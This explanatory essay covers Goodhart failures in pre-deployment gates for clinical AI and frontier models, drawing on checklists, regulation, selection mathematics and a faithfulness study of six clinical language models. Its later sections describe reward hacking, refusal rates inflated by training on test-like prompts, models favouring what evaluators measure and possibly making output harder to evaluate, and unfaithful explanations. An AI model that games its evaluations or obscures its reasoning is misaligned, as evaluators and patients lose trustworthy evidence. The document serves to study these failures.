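# Proxy metrics and Goodhart failures in pre-deployment safety tests and clinical validation

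## What a pre-deployment gate measures and what it is meant to protect

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI system before people rely on it. Hospitals test diagnostic models before using them on patients, regulators review software before a manufacturer may sell it as a medical device, and AI companies test general-purpose models before releasing them. Each evaluation ends in a decision to approve the model, reject it, or test it further, and the rule for making that decision is called a *gate*. The *target outcome* is what the gate is meant to protect. For a hospital, this is patients' health; for an AI company, it is the absence of harmful behaviour after the model's public release.

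Evaluators can rarely observe the target outcome when they decide whether to deploy a model, since most of it happens only after the model is in use. Gates therefore use *proxies*, measures that stand in for the target outcome because they are cheaper or quicker to obtain. A proxy may follow the outcome closely until people choose models by it or train models to score well on it, and then become misleading. A *Goodhart failure* occurs when optimising a proxy weakens or reverses its relation to the target outcome.

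### Two models and a checklist

Suppose a hospital wants a model that flags bloodstream infections, and two vendors each offer one. The hospital's checklist covers accuracy on past cases, consistency when staff run the same case several times, and the confidence the model attaches to its answers. The test set holds 1,000 past patients, 50 of whom had the infection. Model A finds 30 of the 50 and raises 19 false alarms, so it classifies 96.1% of the patients correctly. Model B finds 45 and raises 76 false alarms, so it classifies 91.9% correctly. Suppose model A is also more consistent and more confident. It then scores higher on every item on the checklist, even though it misses 20 infected patients and model B misses only 5.

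The other two lines do little to correct this. A model that misses the same patient every time is still consistent. High confidence is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. A program that answered "no infection" to every case with complete confidence would score 95% on accuracy, beat model B, and be perfectly consistent.

A is probably the wrong choice if an alarm leads only to a blood test, because finding 15 more infections is worth 57 extra false alarms. A could be the better choice if every alarm starts a course of strong antibiotics, or if frequent false alarms lead nurses to ignore the system. The checklist doesn't cover what staff do after an alarm, whether treatment starts sooner, or whether doctors would have caught the same 45 patients unaided. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that writes guidance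 on medical AI, similarly argues that evaluators should estimate the net benefit of using a model, counting the costs and benefits of the actions it leads to and limits such as clinicians' time.

Four of the usual measures need exact definitions.

- *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: 60% for model A, 90% for model B.
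- *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged: 98% for A, 92% for B.
- *AUROC*, the standard measure of *discrimination*, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

AUROC does not depend on where the hospital sets the alarm threshold, so it does not measure how many infections the alarm will miss. All four metrics compare a model's output with a recorded diagnosis, so a researcher can compute them even if the model has never changed any patient's care.

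Medical researchers made this kind of substitution long before AI. In drug trials, the proxy is called a *surrogate endpoint*. For example, researchers measure cholesterol instead of deaths from heart disease because deaths are few and take a long time to occur. To justify the substitution, a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome, and a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough to show this. Some treatments have improved the surrogate without helping patients, or have even harmed them. Similarly, if a new version of a diagnostic model has a higher AUROC than the old one, that improvement has to predict better outcomes for patients.

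### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on a formulation by Keith Hoskin in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. The American psychologist Donald Campbell's parallel law, versions of which go back to 1969, holds that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. His example was the school test, which indicates general achievement well enough under ordinary teaching but loses that value when teachers teach for the score.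 *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) distinguishes Campbell's idea, in which participants exploit a metric, from Goodhart's, in which an inference about a system breaks down when the rules change.

Both versions apply to AI gates. A vendor who knows what is on the hospital's checklist can behave like Campbell's teacher. Goodhart's version can apply without that motive, as long as there is pressure on the measure. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people train, tune or select models to score well on a proxy. It comes in two forms that a gate should distinguish.

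Selecting by a measure determines which candidate goes forward but doesn't change how good any candidate is for patients. A hospital that takes the better scorer of two models applies very little selection pressure. A vendor that builds 200 versions and submits the best scorer applies much more, and the hospital may never hear of the other 199. For purely statistical reasons, the winner's score will tend to overstate its quality.

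Training on a measure changes the model itself by repeatedly adjusting its internal parameters to raise its score. This can produce ways of scoring well that no earlier candidate had. Past evidence that the proxy followed the outcome came from models that were not trained on the proxy, so new evidence is needed to show whether it still does for a model that was. Similarly, in Manheim's classroom example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more and gives marks for asking. The students then ask a great many questions, some of which get in the way of learning.

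### What hospitals ask for

CHAI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024) is among the most detailed gates written for hospitals. It divides the decision into four checkpoints: planning, readiness for a pilot, readiness for full deployment, and monitoring afterwards. CHAI drew up the items by surveying its community and discussing the results, and kept mainly those that at least half of the respondents rated "Extremely Important". A Reporter collects the evidence for each item, and a Reviewer, who may be an executive of the same organisation, marks the item as met, partly met or not met. CHAI recommends outside review but does not require it. The checklist has no pass mark; CHAI describes it as material for "go/no-go decisions", which the hospital makes by its own standards.

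CHAI (2024) lists more than 130 questions for the pilot stage, many of them about model performance. They cover whether the team has documented its metrics, set clear decision thresholds, checked calibration across sites and subgroups, and drawn up an error matrix, the table of correct and incorrect results used to calculate sensitivity and specificity. One item is whether the results are acceptable by internal and external standards, but it names no standard. Several others concern proxies, but these are proxies inside the model. In the example given, a model uses the cost of a patient's care to decide who gets extra help, and the team has to consider whether this proxy might treat disadvantaged groups unfairly and whether some "ground truth" could replace it.

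The gate's own proxies come up in a later group of questions, where the team must state a measure of clinical outcome "beyond model performance metrics", justify it, and explain whether the data will arrive in time. These questions require only a plan to measure outcomes, so they can all receive a yes before anyone has measured one. CHAI's specimen answers show how easily model performance can be confused with clinical outcome. Asked whether an outcome measure will be available, the specimen Reporter replies that the team used retrospective data to evaluate model performance, which does not answer the question. A second, better specimen names emergency admissions as the outcome, but the imaginary Reviewer grants only "Partial" and asks why the team chose that measure.

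The requirement is stricter before full deployment, when the hospital should show that the model is superior to the standard of care. CHAI (2024) gives improvements in "error rates, efficiency, or outcomes" as examples. Because these are alternatives, a hospital could answer the question as CHAI worded it by showing fewer errors, without any information about its patients' health.

Duke University's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for fast-track reviews, is stricter about where the evidence comes from. The supporting evidence it lists includes conclusions on safety and efficacy from prospective data, which a team collects going forward instead of pulling from old records, and results from a small, representative group of patients. The form also calls for an account of what false positives, false negatives and invented output could do. This brings the test closer to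 clinical practice, but a small group of patients will still rarely be enough to detect a change in deaths or complications. The results will therefore mostly still measure performance, though under better conditions.

Part of the reason is timing. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a textbook chapter for academic medical centres, describes a sequence of gates. The hospital first validates the model on its own past patients. It then runs a *silent trial*, in which the model works on live data but its output is hidden from those giving care. The model goes live only after a second gate. The chapter divides measures into technical ones such as AUROC, operational ones such as how often clinicians override the model, and outcome measures such as deaths from sepsis. In this scheme, outcome measures belong to the monitoring of the live system, since a model cannot change anyone's treatment while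 its output is hidden. The chapter also claims that monitoring most often fails because it tracks only the technical measures, which is plausible, though the chapter gives no count of failures.

Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* reported on 18 June 2026 that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had launched a voluntary certificate for organisations that use AI responsibly. The certificate covers governance, data management, monitoring and training. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it does not validate individual AI products, so a certified hospital may still approve a model based on its accuracy.

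### What regulators ask for

In the United States, some clinical software never goes before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) sets out. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use the kind of medical information clinicians already use, and it must offer them options rather than orders. The developer must also explain the software, including its validation and limitations, well enough for a clinician to independently review the basis of a recommendation. The conditions therefore require the developer to describe how it validated the product, but they do not require a minimum accuracy or evidence about patients.

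The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate. Legal commentators disagree somewhat about the rest. The same article says the FDA also removed its earlier discussion of automation and of time-critical decisions, but Mondaq's other commentary still tells companies to expect oversight if their software issues time-critical directives. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) finds no express change in the agency's approach to AI but predicts that more AI tools will reach clinicians without FDA review, so the hospital's gate may be the only one those tools pass through.

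One day later, Mondaq reports, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The guidance had told manufacturers to show an accepted link between the software's output and the clinical condition, correct processing of the input data, and output that serves its purpose in the intended patients. Software that counts as a device still needs authorisation unless the FDA exempts it. Manufacturers usually get it by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, and for diagnostic software, performance testing is generally enough. The FDA has no standing requirement for a trial of patients' outcomes.

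Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a single score, fits this route badly, and the rules for it are unsettled. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper inviting views on risk assessment, premarket evaluation and postmarket monitoring. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as a "competency-based approach". If manufacturers demonstrate competency by examination, the examination score will be another proxy. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question the agency's authority over devices able to perform a doctor's duties. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

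European law refers to outcomes more explicitly. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation that covers clinical benefit, which it defines by outcomes that matter to patients. These include outcomes related to diagnosis, so a diagnostic model can qualify by diagnosing well. The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies directly on performance measures. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness for the systems it classes as high-risk, and developers must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. These regulations also require a clinical evaluation, but they have no general rule that it must include a trial of patients' outcomes.

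### What frontier laboratories ask for

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, write their own gates. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both set thresholds of dangerous capability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack, and tie safeguards to them. Staff and outside testers check a model against these thresholds by giving it tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity and judging the results. These tests are performance measures. Neither company requires evidence about harm in actual use before a first release, and such evidence would be hard to get at that stage.

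Unlike in the hospital's test, a high score on a dangerous task counts against release, at least until safeguards are in place, so the more serious error is a score that is too low. Testers check the safeguards separately by sending harmful requests and recording how often the model refuses, and here a high score is good. If the developer has also trained the model on requests much like those in the test, that training has put optimisation pressure on the refusal rate, which may then be a poor guide to how often the model refuses harmful requests worded differently.

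## Mathematical reasons why choosing by a proxy can fail

The simplest mathematical account of a proxy treats a candidate's score as its true quality plus an error. Whether choosing by the score is safe then depends on how large the error can get, whether it is related to quality, and whether anyone can influence it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this choice can go wrong. The paper's examples include wind speeds and school tests; the hospital examples below are added here as illustrations.

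*Regressional* failures come from chance. A candidate with a very high score probably has both high quality and a favourable error, so its quality is lower than the score suggests. If a hospital tests 20 infection models on a few hundred patients, the top scorer will usually be a good model whose score was also raised by which patients happened to be in the sample.

*Extremal* failures occur when a relation that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones. Suppose a hospital has found that, among infection models with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, those with higher scores gave more useful warnings. A new model then scores 0.99. It may have reached that score by using antibiotic orders, which doctors write once they already suspect an infection, so its warnings would come too late to help. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures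 to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

*Causal* failures occur when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the outcome. Language models with more medical knowledge may also answer more consistently, since a model tends to repeat an answer it has learned. But a vendor can also raise consistency by switching off the randomness in the model's word choice, without adding to its medical knowledge. In a similar example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a learned score may come to reward length, and choosing by that score produces longer answers that are no better.

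*Adversarial* failures involve another party with its own aims. A vendor whose payment depends on passing the gate could train its model on the public cases from which the hospital draws its test. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when the evaluator's own incentive created the problem, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The other party can exploit any of the first three mechanisms, so a hospital may not be able to tell from a suspicious score alone whether anyone meant to mislead it.

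### Choosing the best of 20 candidates

As a simple example of the regressional case, suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Since quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, candidates with a given score have an average quality of half that score.

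The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 20 scores averages 1.87 × √2, or 2.64, with half of that average coming from quality and half from luck.

| Candidates tested | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overrating | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
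| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.75 |

Testing more candidates still helps here, because the winner of 100 is better on average than the winner of 20. However, the overrating grows just as fast as the winner's true quality. A hospital that needs a true quality of 2 and treats scores as true quality would approve the typical winner in each of the last three rows, although all three have a true quality below 2.

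*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects it. The evaluator combines each score with prior knowledge of how much quality varies, which in this example means halving every score. This gives a fair estimate of the winner's quality, but the winner stays the same because halving doesn't change the order. The correction can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others, for example if one vendor tested its model on 200 patients and another on 20,000. The hospital can make the correction only if it knows how large the errors are.

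### When more selection stops helping

In the table, quality keeps rising however many candidates the hospital tests. This result depends on the errors being normal and independent of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also models the proxy as quality plus error, but varies the distributions. It finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

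In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang study, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, so each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor. Once the pass mark is above 1, candidates can pass only if an error raises their score. Raising the mark further cuts every candidate's chance of passing by the same proportion, so the mix of candidates that pass stays the same. If quality and error have equal variance, the average quality of those that pass stops rising at about 0.74, compared with 0.5 for all candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law, meaning that further optimisation is useless but does no harm. The *strong* law, under which it does harm, can apply when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has. Among the top scorers, a higher score then goes with lower quality.

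For thick-tailed errors, they suggest as a rough limit that an evaluator should keep at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. That is about half of them at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far too strict for normally distributed errors. In the table, the correlation is only 0.71, and picking the best of 200 still helps. A hospital therefore can't determine from the correlation alone how selective it can safely be.

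*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, as the pass mark rises indefinitely, the expected quality of the candidates that pass approaches the average of all candidates if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. A very high score then almost always results from a very large error, which carries no information about quality. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

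Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are trained to score answers by how much people would like them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. They caution that the errors are probably not independent of quality, and this can matter as much as the tail. Suppose half of the candidates are sound models with a true quality of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are erratic models with a true quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. All the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Candidates that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.62, compared with 0.5 overall, because more of the sound models score that high. The average falls to 0.13 among those that score above 2 and to almost zero above 3, because erratic models produce most of the scores above 2 and nearly all of those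 above 3.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an extreme case of this, in which the errors average zero at every level of quality but have the thickest tail where quality is worst. As selection increases, expected quality falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and also finds that heavy-tailed errors can lead to over-optimisation. It reports that when the tails are light, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. That result must rest on further conditions, because the errors of the sound and erratic models are light-tailed.

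Causal breaks and gaming can stop quality from improving as the score rises, even when the distributions are ordinary. If vendors raise consistency by removing randomness, the score rises without any gain in the model's knowledge. Quality falls if the change also does harm, for example by taking up months of work on the test cases that would otherwise have gone into making the model useful on a ward.

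### Why an accurate predictor can pick the worst candidate

Even a proxy that has predicted quality very accurately in the past can have these problems. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) shows this for models that predict how good a chemical, a material or a neural network will be, which researchers use to avoid an expensive test. The same mathematics applies to a gate that ranks medical models by a cheap score.

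A common measure of predictive accuracy is R-squared, which compares the squared errors of the predictions with the variation in true quality. A perfect predictor has an R-squared of 1. Following Ma and Zhao's construction, suppose half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A predictor gives the exact value for 999 of them but rates one of the worthless candidates at 1.1. Its R-squared is 0.995, yet its top choice is worthless. Conversely, if two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and a predictor rates them at 0 and 11, its R-squared is −199, but it still picks the better one.

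Two predictors with the same mean squared error can also lead to different choices. Suppose that one of 100 candidates is worth 1, the rest are worth nothing, and we choose the candidate with the highest predicted value. Predictor A is wrong by 0.2 on every candidate, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It predicts at least 0.8 for the good candidate and at most 0.2 for the others, so we choose correctly. Predictor B is exactly right about 99 candidates but predicts 2 for one worthless candidate, so we choose that one. Both have a mean squared error of 0.04, because B's single large error, averaged over all 100 candidates, equals A's many small ones.

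These worst cases, built for a proof, show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good choice, but not how often accurate predictors choose badly. Ma and Zhao give some indication of this. They trained 432 predictors on three design tasks for which the true quality of every candidate was known, and compared each predictor's R-squared with how much quality its choices lost. On the two tasks that involved choosing settings for machine-learning models, R-squared was a reasonable guide, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. On the third, choosing among 15,625 neural-network designs, the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.33. None of the tasks was a clinical gate, so the figures may not apply to hospitals.

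Ma and Zhao also bound the *selection tax*, the expected amount by which an imperfect proxy overrates the best-scoring of several candidates. If the proxy's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tax for N candidates is at most 2σ√(ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds even if the candidates' errors are correlated. For the lower bound, they assume that all candidates are equally good and have independent normal errors, so luck alone determines which one scores best. The tax then also grows in proportion to √(ln N), which means that no general upper bound could grow more slowly.

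This growth is slow, since going from 20 to 200 candidates raises √(ln N) by only a third. The overestimate can still be large if each score is imprecise. Suppose a vendor builds 200 versions of a model, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, and tests them on 50 infected patients. If the versions miss patients independently, the highest-scoring one will detect about 47 of the 50 on average. The vendor would then report a sensitivity of 94% for a model no better than the other 199. In practice, the versions would tend to miss the same difficult patients, which reduces the effective number of candidates and therefore the overestimate.

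Ma and Zhao require a proxy to put candidates in the right order, rather than to score them accurately. The proxy's choice is within a given tolerance of the best candidate in every possible pool if and only if the proxy never reverses two candidates whose true quality differs by more than that tolerance. If it does reverse such a pair, it chooses badly from a pool containing only those two. If it never does, the candidate with the top score cannot be worse than the best one by more than the tolerance, because that would itself be such a reversal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the order of the true objective.

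A proxy that overrates every model by ten points still ranks them correctly, so it does no harm when a hospital only needs to choose the best one. It can do harm if the hospital also has a pass mark, because the best model may score above the mark when its true performance is below it. A test used for both purposes must rank the models correctly and measure the winner's performance accurately.

### Whether adding more metrics helps

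One remedy for an unreliable proxy is to combine several proxies. Manheim recommends this for judging academics, where an evaluator could combine conference invitations, funding and publications, each an imperfect measure. How much this helps depends on whether the metrics fail for the same reason.

Suppose every metric on a hospital's checklist is the sum of true quality, a shortcut shared by all the metrics, and noise specific to that metric. The three parts are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The shortcut might be the model's ability to recognise the portable X-ray machine that staff use for the sickest patients. This could raise accuracy, sensitivity and AUROC together on the hospital's own records without telling doctors anything new.

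Averaging k such metrics divides the variance of the noise by k but does not reduce the error from the shared shortcut. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula for the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. Here ε² is 1 + 1/k, so the correlation is 0.58 with one metric and 0.67 with five, and it stays below 0.71 however many metrics the hospital adds. Without the shared shortcut, ten metrics would reach 0.95.

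With a very large number of metrics, the average is quality plus the shortcut, the same sum as in the table above. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates would have an expected quality of 1.77 and would rely on the shortcut to the same extent. Because averaging removes the noise, each candidate would get almost the same score if the hospital repeated the test, which could make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

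A single metric free of the shortcut does as well as all the flawed metrics combined. If it equals quality plus noise of variance 1, its correlation with quality is 0.71. Averaging it equally with the flawed metrics' combined score raises the correlation to 0.82. If the shortcut depends on local equipment, results from a hospital with different equipment might provide such a metric, but another statistic from the same records would not.

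### How effort moves to what the evaluator measures

Adding metrics also does not help with qualities that none of them measures. Wang and colleagues describe evaluation as compression: it reduces many qualities to one score, so different behaviours can score the same. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may both earn full marks. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models how an optimised system responds to this kind of evaluation.

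In this model, quality has several dimensions, and the evaluator measures only some of them. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among all the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. Its weight on a measured dimension is λ times the evaluator's weight plus (1 − λ) times the true weight, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the evaluator's weights count. Its weight on an unmeasured dimension is just (1 − λ) times the true weight.

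In a simple example, a diagnostic model has two equally important dimensions of quality: accuracy on test cases, which the gate measures, and clarity of warnings, which the gate ignores. The evaluator gives accuracy its true weight but gives clarity only 1 − λ of its true weight. Quality in each dimension grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so total quality is highest when effort is divided equally. If λ is 0.5, the evaluator's score is highest when 80% of effort goes to accuracy and 20% to clarity, and total quality is about 5% below its maximum. If λ is 0.9, 99% of effort goes to accuracy and the loss is about 23%.

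Wang and Huang prove the general version as their Proposition 1. Under their assumptions, unmeasured dimensions never receive more effort than they would ideally, and total quality is lower than the same budget could have achieved. They acknowledge that the core of the proposition comes from a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about employees who neglect tasks that are hard to measure. The proposition compares the system with an ideal one, so it does not show that training on a partial metric makes a model worse than before, since training may also increase the total budget. Wang and Huang add that effort on a measured dimension can improve related unmeasured ones, which reduces the loss.

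Proposition 2 concerns AI systems that use tools such as search engines or databases. If each tool adds a dimension of quality and each pair of tools that interact adds another, the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools that all interact give 55 dimensions, and 100 give 5,050. Five tests per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions in the smaller system and 10% in the larger one. The proof that coverage falls towards zero is sound as long as evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion grows as coverage falls, but they base this on Proposition 1, which shows only that a distortion exists.

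Wang and Huang's two corollaries are less well supported. One uses an index, the system's weight on a dimension divided by the dimension's true weight, to predict before deployment which dimensions a system will favour. The predicted ranking follows only if the dimensions are equally important, because a very important dimension can receive the most effort even when the system undervalues it. The other corollary is that better measurement and better training reinforce each other, which Wang and Huang support with an intuition rather than a proof.

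Wang and Huang make two further conjectures. The first is that a system above some level of capability will spend part of its effort on making its output harder to evaluate, instead of merely favouring what the evaluator measures. The second is that making a system more capable could then leave its users worse off over some range of capability. Both also assume that evaluation covers no more, and may cover less, as systems become more capable. Wang and Huang describe this assumption as plausible but not undeniable, and their argument for the capability threshold is incomplete. The model therefore gives a hospital or laboratory a reason to look for qualities its tests neglect, but doesn't establish that a capable system will undermine those tests.

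### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Some imperfect proxies are safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal condition for this in terms of *policies*, the rules a system uses to choose its actions. A proxy is *hackable* within a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true goal rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and a change of policy within the set that raises the expected score can never lower the expected true value.

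Their example is a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but has a lower true value (1 versus 2).

Similar arithmetic applies to a gate that counts the diseases a model can detect. Suppose there are three diseases, and detecting them is worth 1, 1.5 and 2. Counting each as one point is unhackable, since any two are worth more than any one. If the third is worth 3 instead, a model that detects only the first two scores 2 points and is worth 2.5, while a model that detects only the third scores 1 point and is worth 3, so the gate would pick the wrong model. Whether an equal count is safe depends on how much the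 values of detecting each disease differ, which nobody can determine from the score alone.

Skalse and colleagues show that whether a proxy can be hacked depends on which policies are available. If a developer can adjust the policy slightly in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does or gives them all the same score. This is because the expected score and the expected true value are both weighted sums of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If neither condition holds, some small adjustment will raise the expected score and lower the expected true value. Considering only policies that already score almost perfectly doesn't help, because the developer can still make such adjustments among them.

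The result is more favourable when the set of policies is finite. If at least two of the policies behave differently, an unhackable proxy always exists that distinguishes between policies without reproducing the true ranking exactly. For a fixed list of candidates, unhackability amounts to Ma and Zhao's ordering condition with a tolerance of zero. The theorem does not show that AUROC or any other familiar measure is such a proxy.

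This gives a formal reason to treat selection and training differently. A hospital choosing among twelve finished models has a finite set of options, so an imperfect measure may still rank them all acceptably. A developer who trains a model on the same measure can move through a continuous range of policies, and there are almost certainly small changes within that range that raise the score but reduce quality.

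A hackable proxy may do no harm in practice, because training might never reach the policies on which the proxy and the goal disagree, particularly if the developer stops early. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, and leave for future work the question of when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation. The example of sound and erratic models shows why the limit on optimisation must be specific. With the same proxy and candidates, a pass mark of 1 improved the average quality of the selected models, but a pass mark of 2 made it worse than choosing at random. An evaluator who saw only the scores could not tell whether a pass mark was too high, and would have to check the true quality of the models it selects.

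## Accuracy, consistency and agreement tested on six clinical language models

A hospital can easily check whether a language model answers exam questions correctly, whether it repeats its answers, and whether other models agree with it. Doctors are learning to check for repeated answers when they use a model on individual patients. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, recommends sending the same prompt three to five times. In its example, the model rates a heart patient's risk of readmission as high in four of five runs. The tutorial treats this consistency as grounds for more confidence, but warns that a consensus may still reflect the model's bias.

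*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compared accuracy, consistency and agreement with the *faithfulness* of the models' explanations. An explanation is faithful if it names what led to the answer. A model could learn to associate sudden confusion in elderly patients with delirium, pick the right option for that reason, and then justify it with findings it never used. A doctor reading the explanation would not notice this shortcut, which might fail on an unusual patient. Faithfulness is also a proxy here, because the study included no patients.

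### How the study measured faithfulness

Bolla and colleagues gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing exam questions. Each question describes a patient and offers five answers. The models had to reason step by step, list three to five key clinical concepts, and choose one answer. MedGemma and OpenBioLLM specialise in medicine, while GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5 and a smaller, distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 are general-purpose models. The study uses three metrics.

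- The *Explanation Stability Index* measures how similar a model's explanations are when it answers the same question ten times. Software converts each explanation into a vector *e* that represents its meaning, and the index is the average cosine similarity over all 45 pairs: 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), where n is 10 and the sum runs over i < j.
- The *Causal Faithfulness Score* tests the cited concepts. The researchers remove one concept at a time from the question and ask the model again. The score is the number of concepts whose removal changes the answer, divided by the number of concepts cited.
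- The *Perturbation Stability Score* tests sensitivity to wording. GPT-4o-mini writes three paraphrases of each question, and the score is the share that receive the original answer.

The ten runs also give *answer consistency*, the share of runs that produce the same answer.

In the paper's worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what further tests would most likely show, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts: dysmorphic features, cardiac anomalies, maternal substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Removing dysmorphic features or maternal substance use left the answer unchanged. Removing cardiac anomalies changed it to the "double bubble" sign, which indicates a blocked bowel. Removing DiGeorge syndrome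 or hypoparathyroidism also changed the answer, so the score was 3/5, or 0.60.

The last two results are odd because both concepts are the model's own conclusions and don't appear in the patient's description as printed. The researchers may have removed something else, such as the answer option about parathyroid hormone, or the model may have changed its answer to an unchanged question. Without these two concepts, the score would be 1/3. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer on one of the three paraphrases of this case, which suggests that its answer was already unstable.

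### A gate built from the results

Across all six models, only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The average faithfulness score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. The score correlated negatively with answer consistency, both within every model and over all 900 combinations of model and question (rank correlation −0.466). Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of cited concepts. Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and consensus are incomplete signals of safety.

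Suppose a hospital uses these results for a gate that requires an accuracy of at least 0.80 and a consistency of at least 0.90.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer consistency | Faithfulness score | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.23 | Pass |
| MiniMax | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.13 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.33 | Pass |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.25 | Fail |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.28 | Fail |
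| OpenBioLLM | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.28 | Fail |

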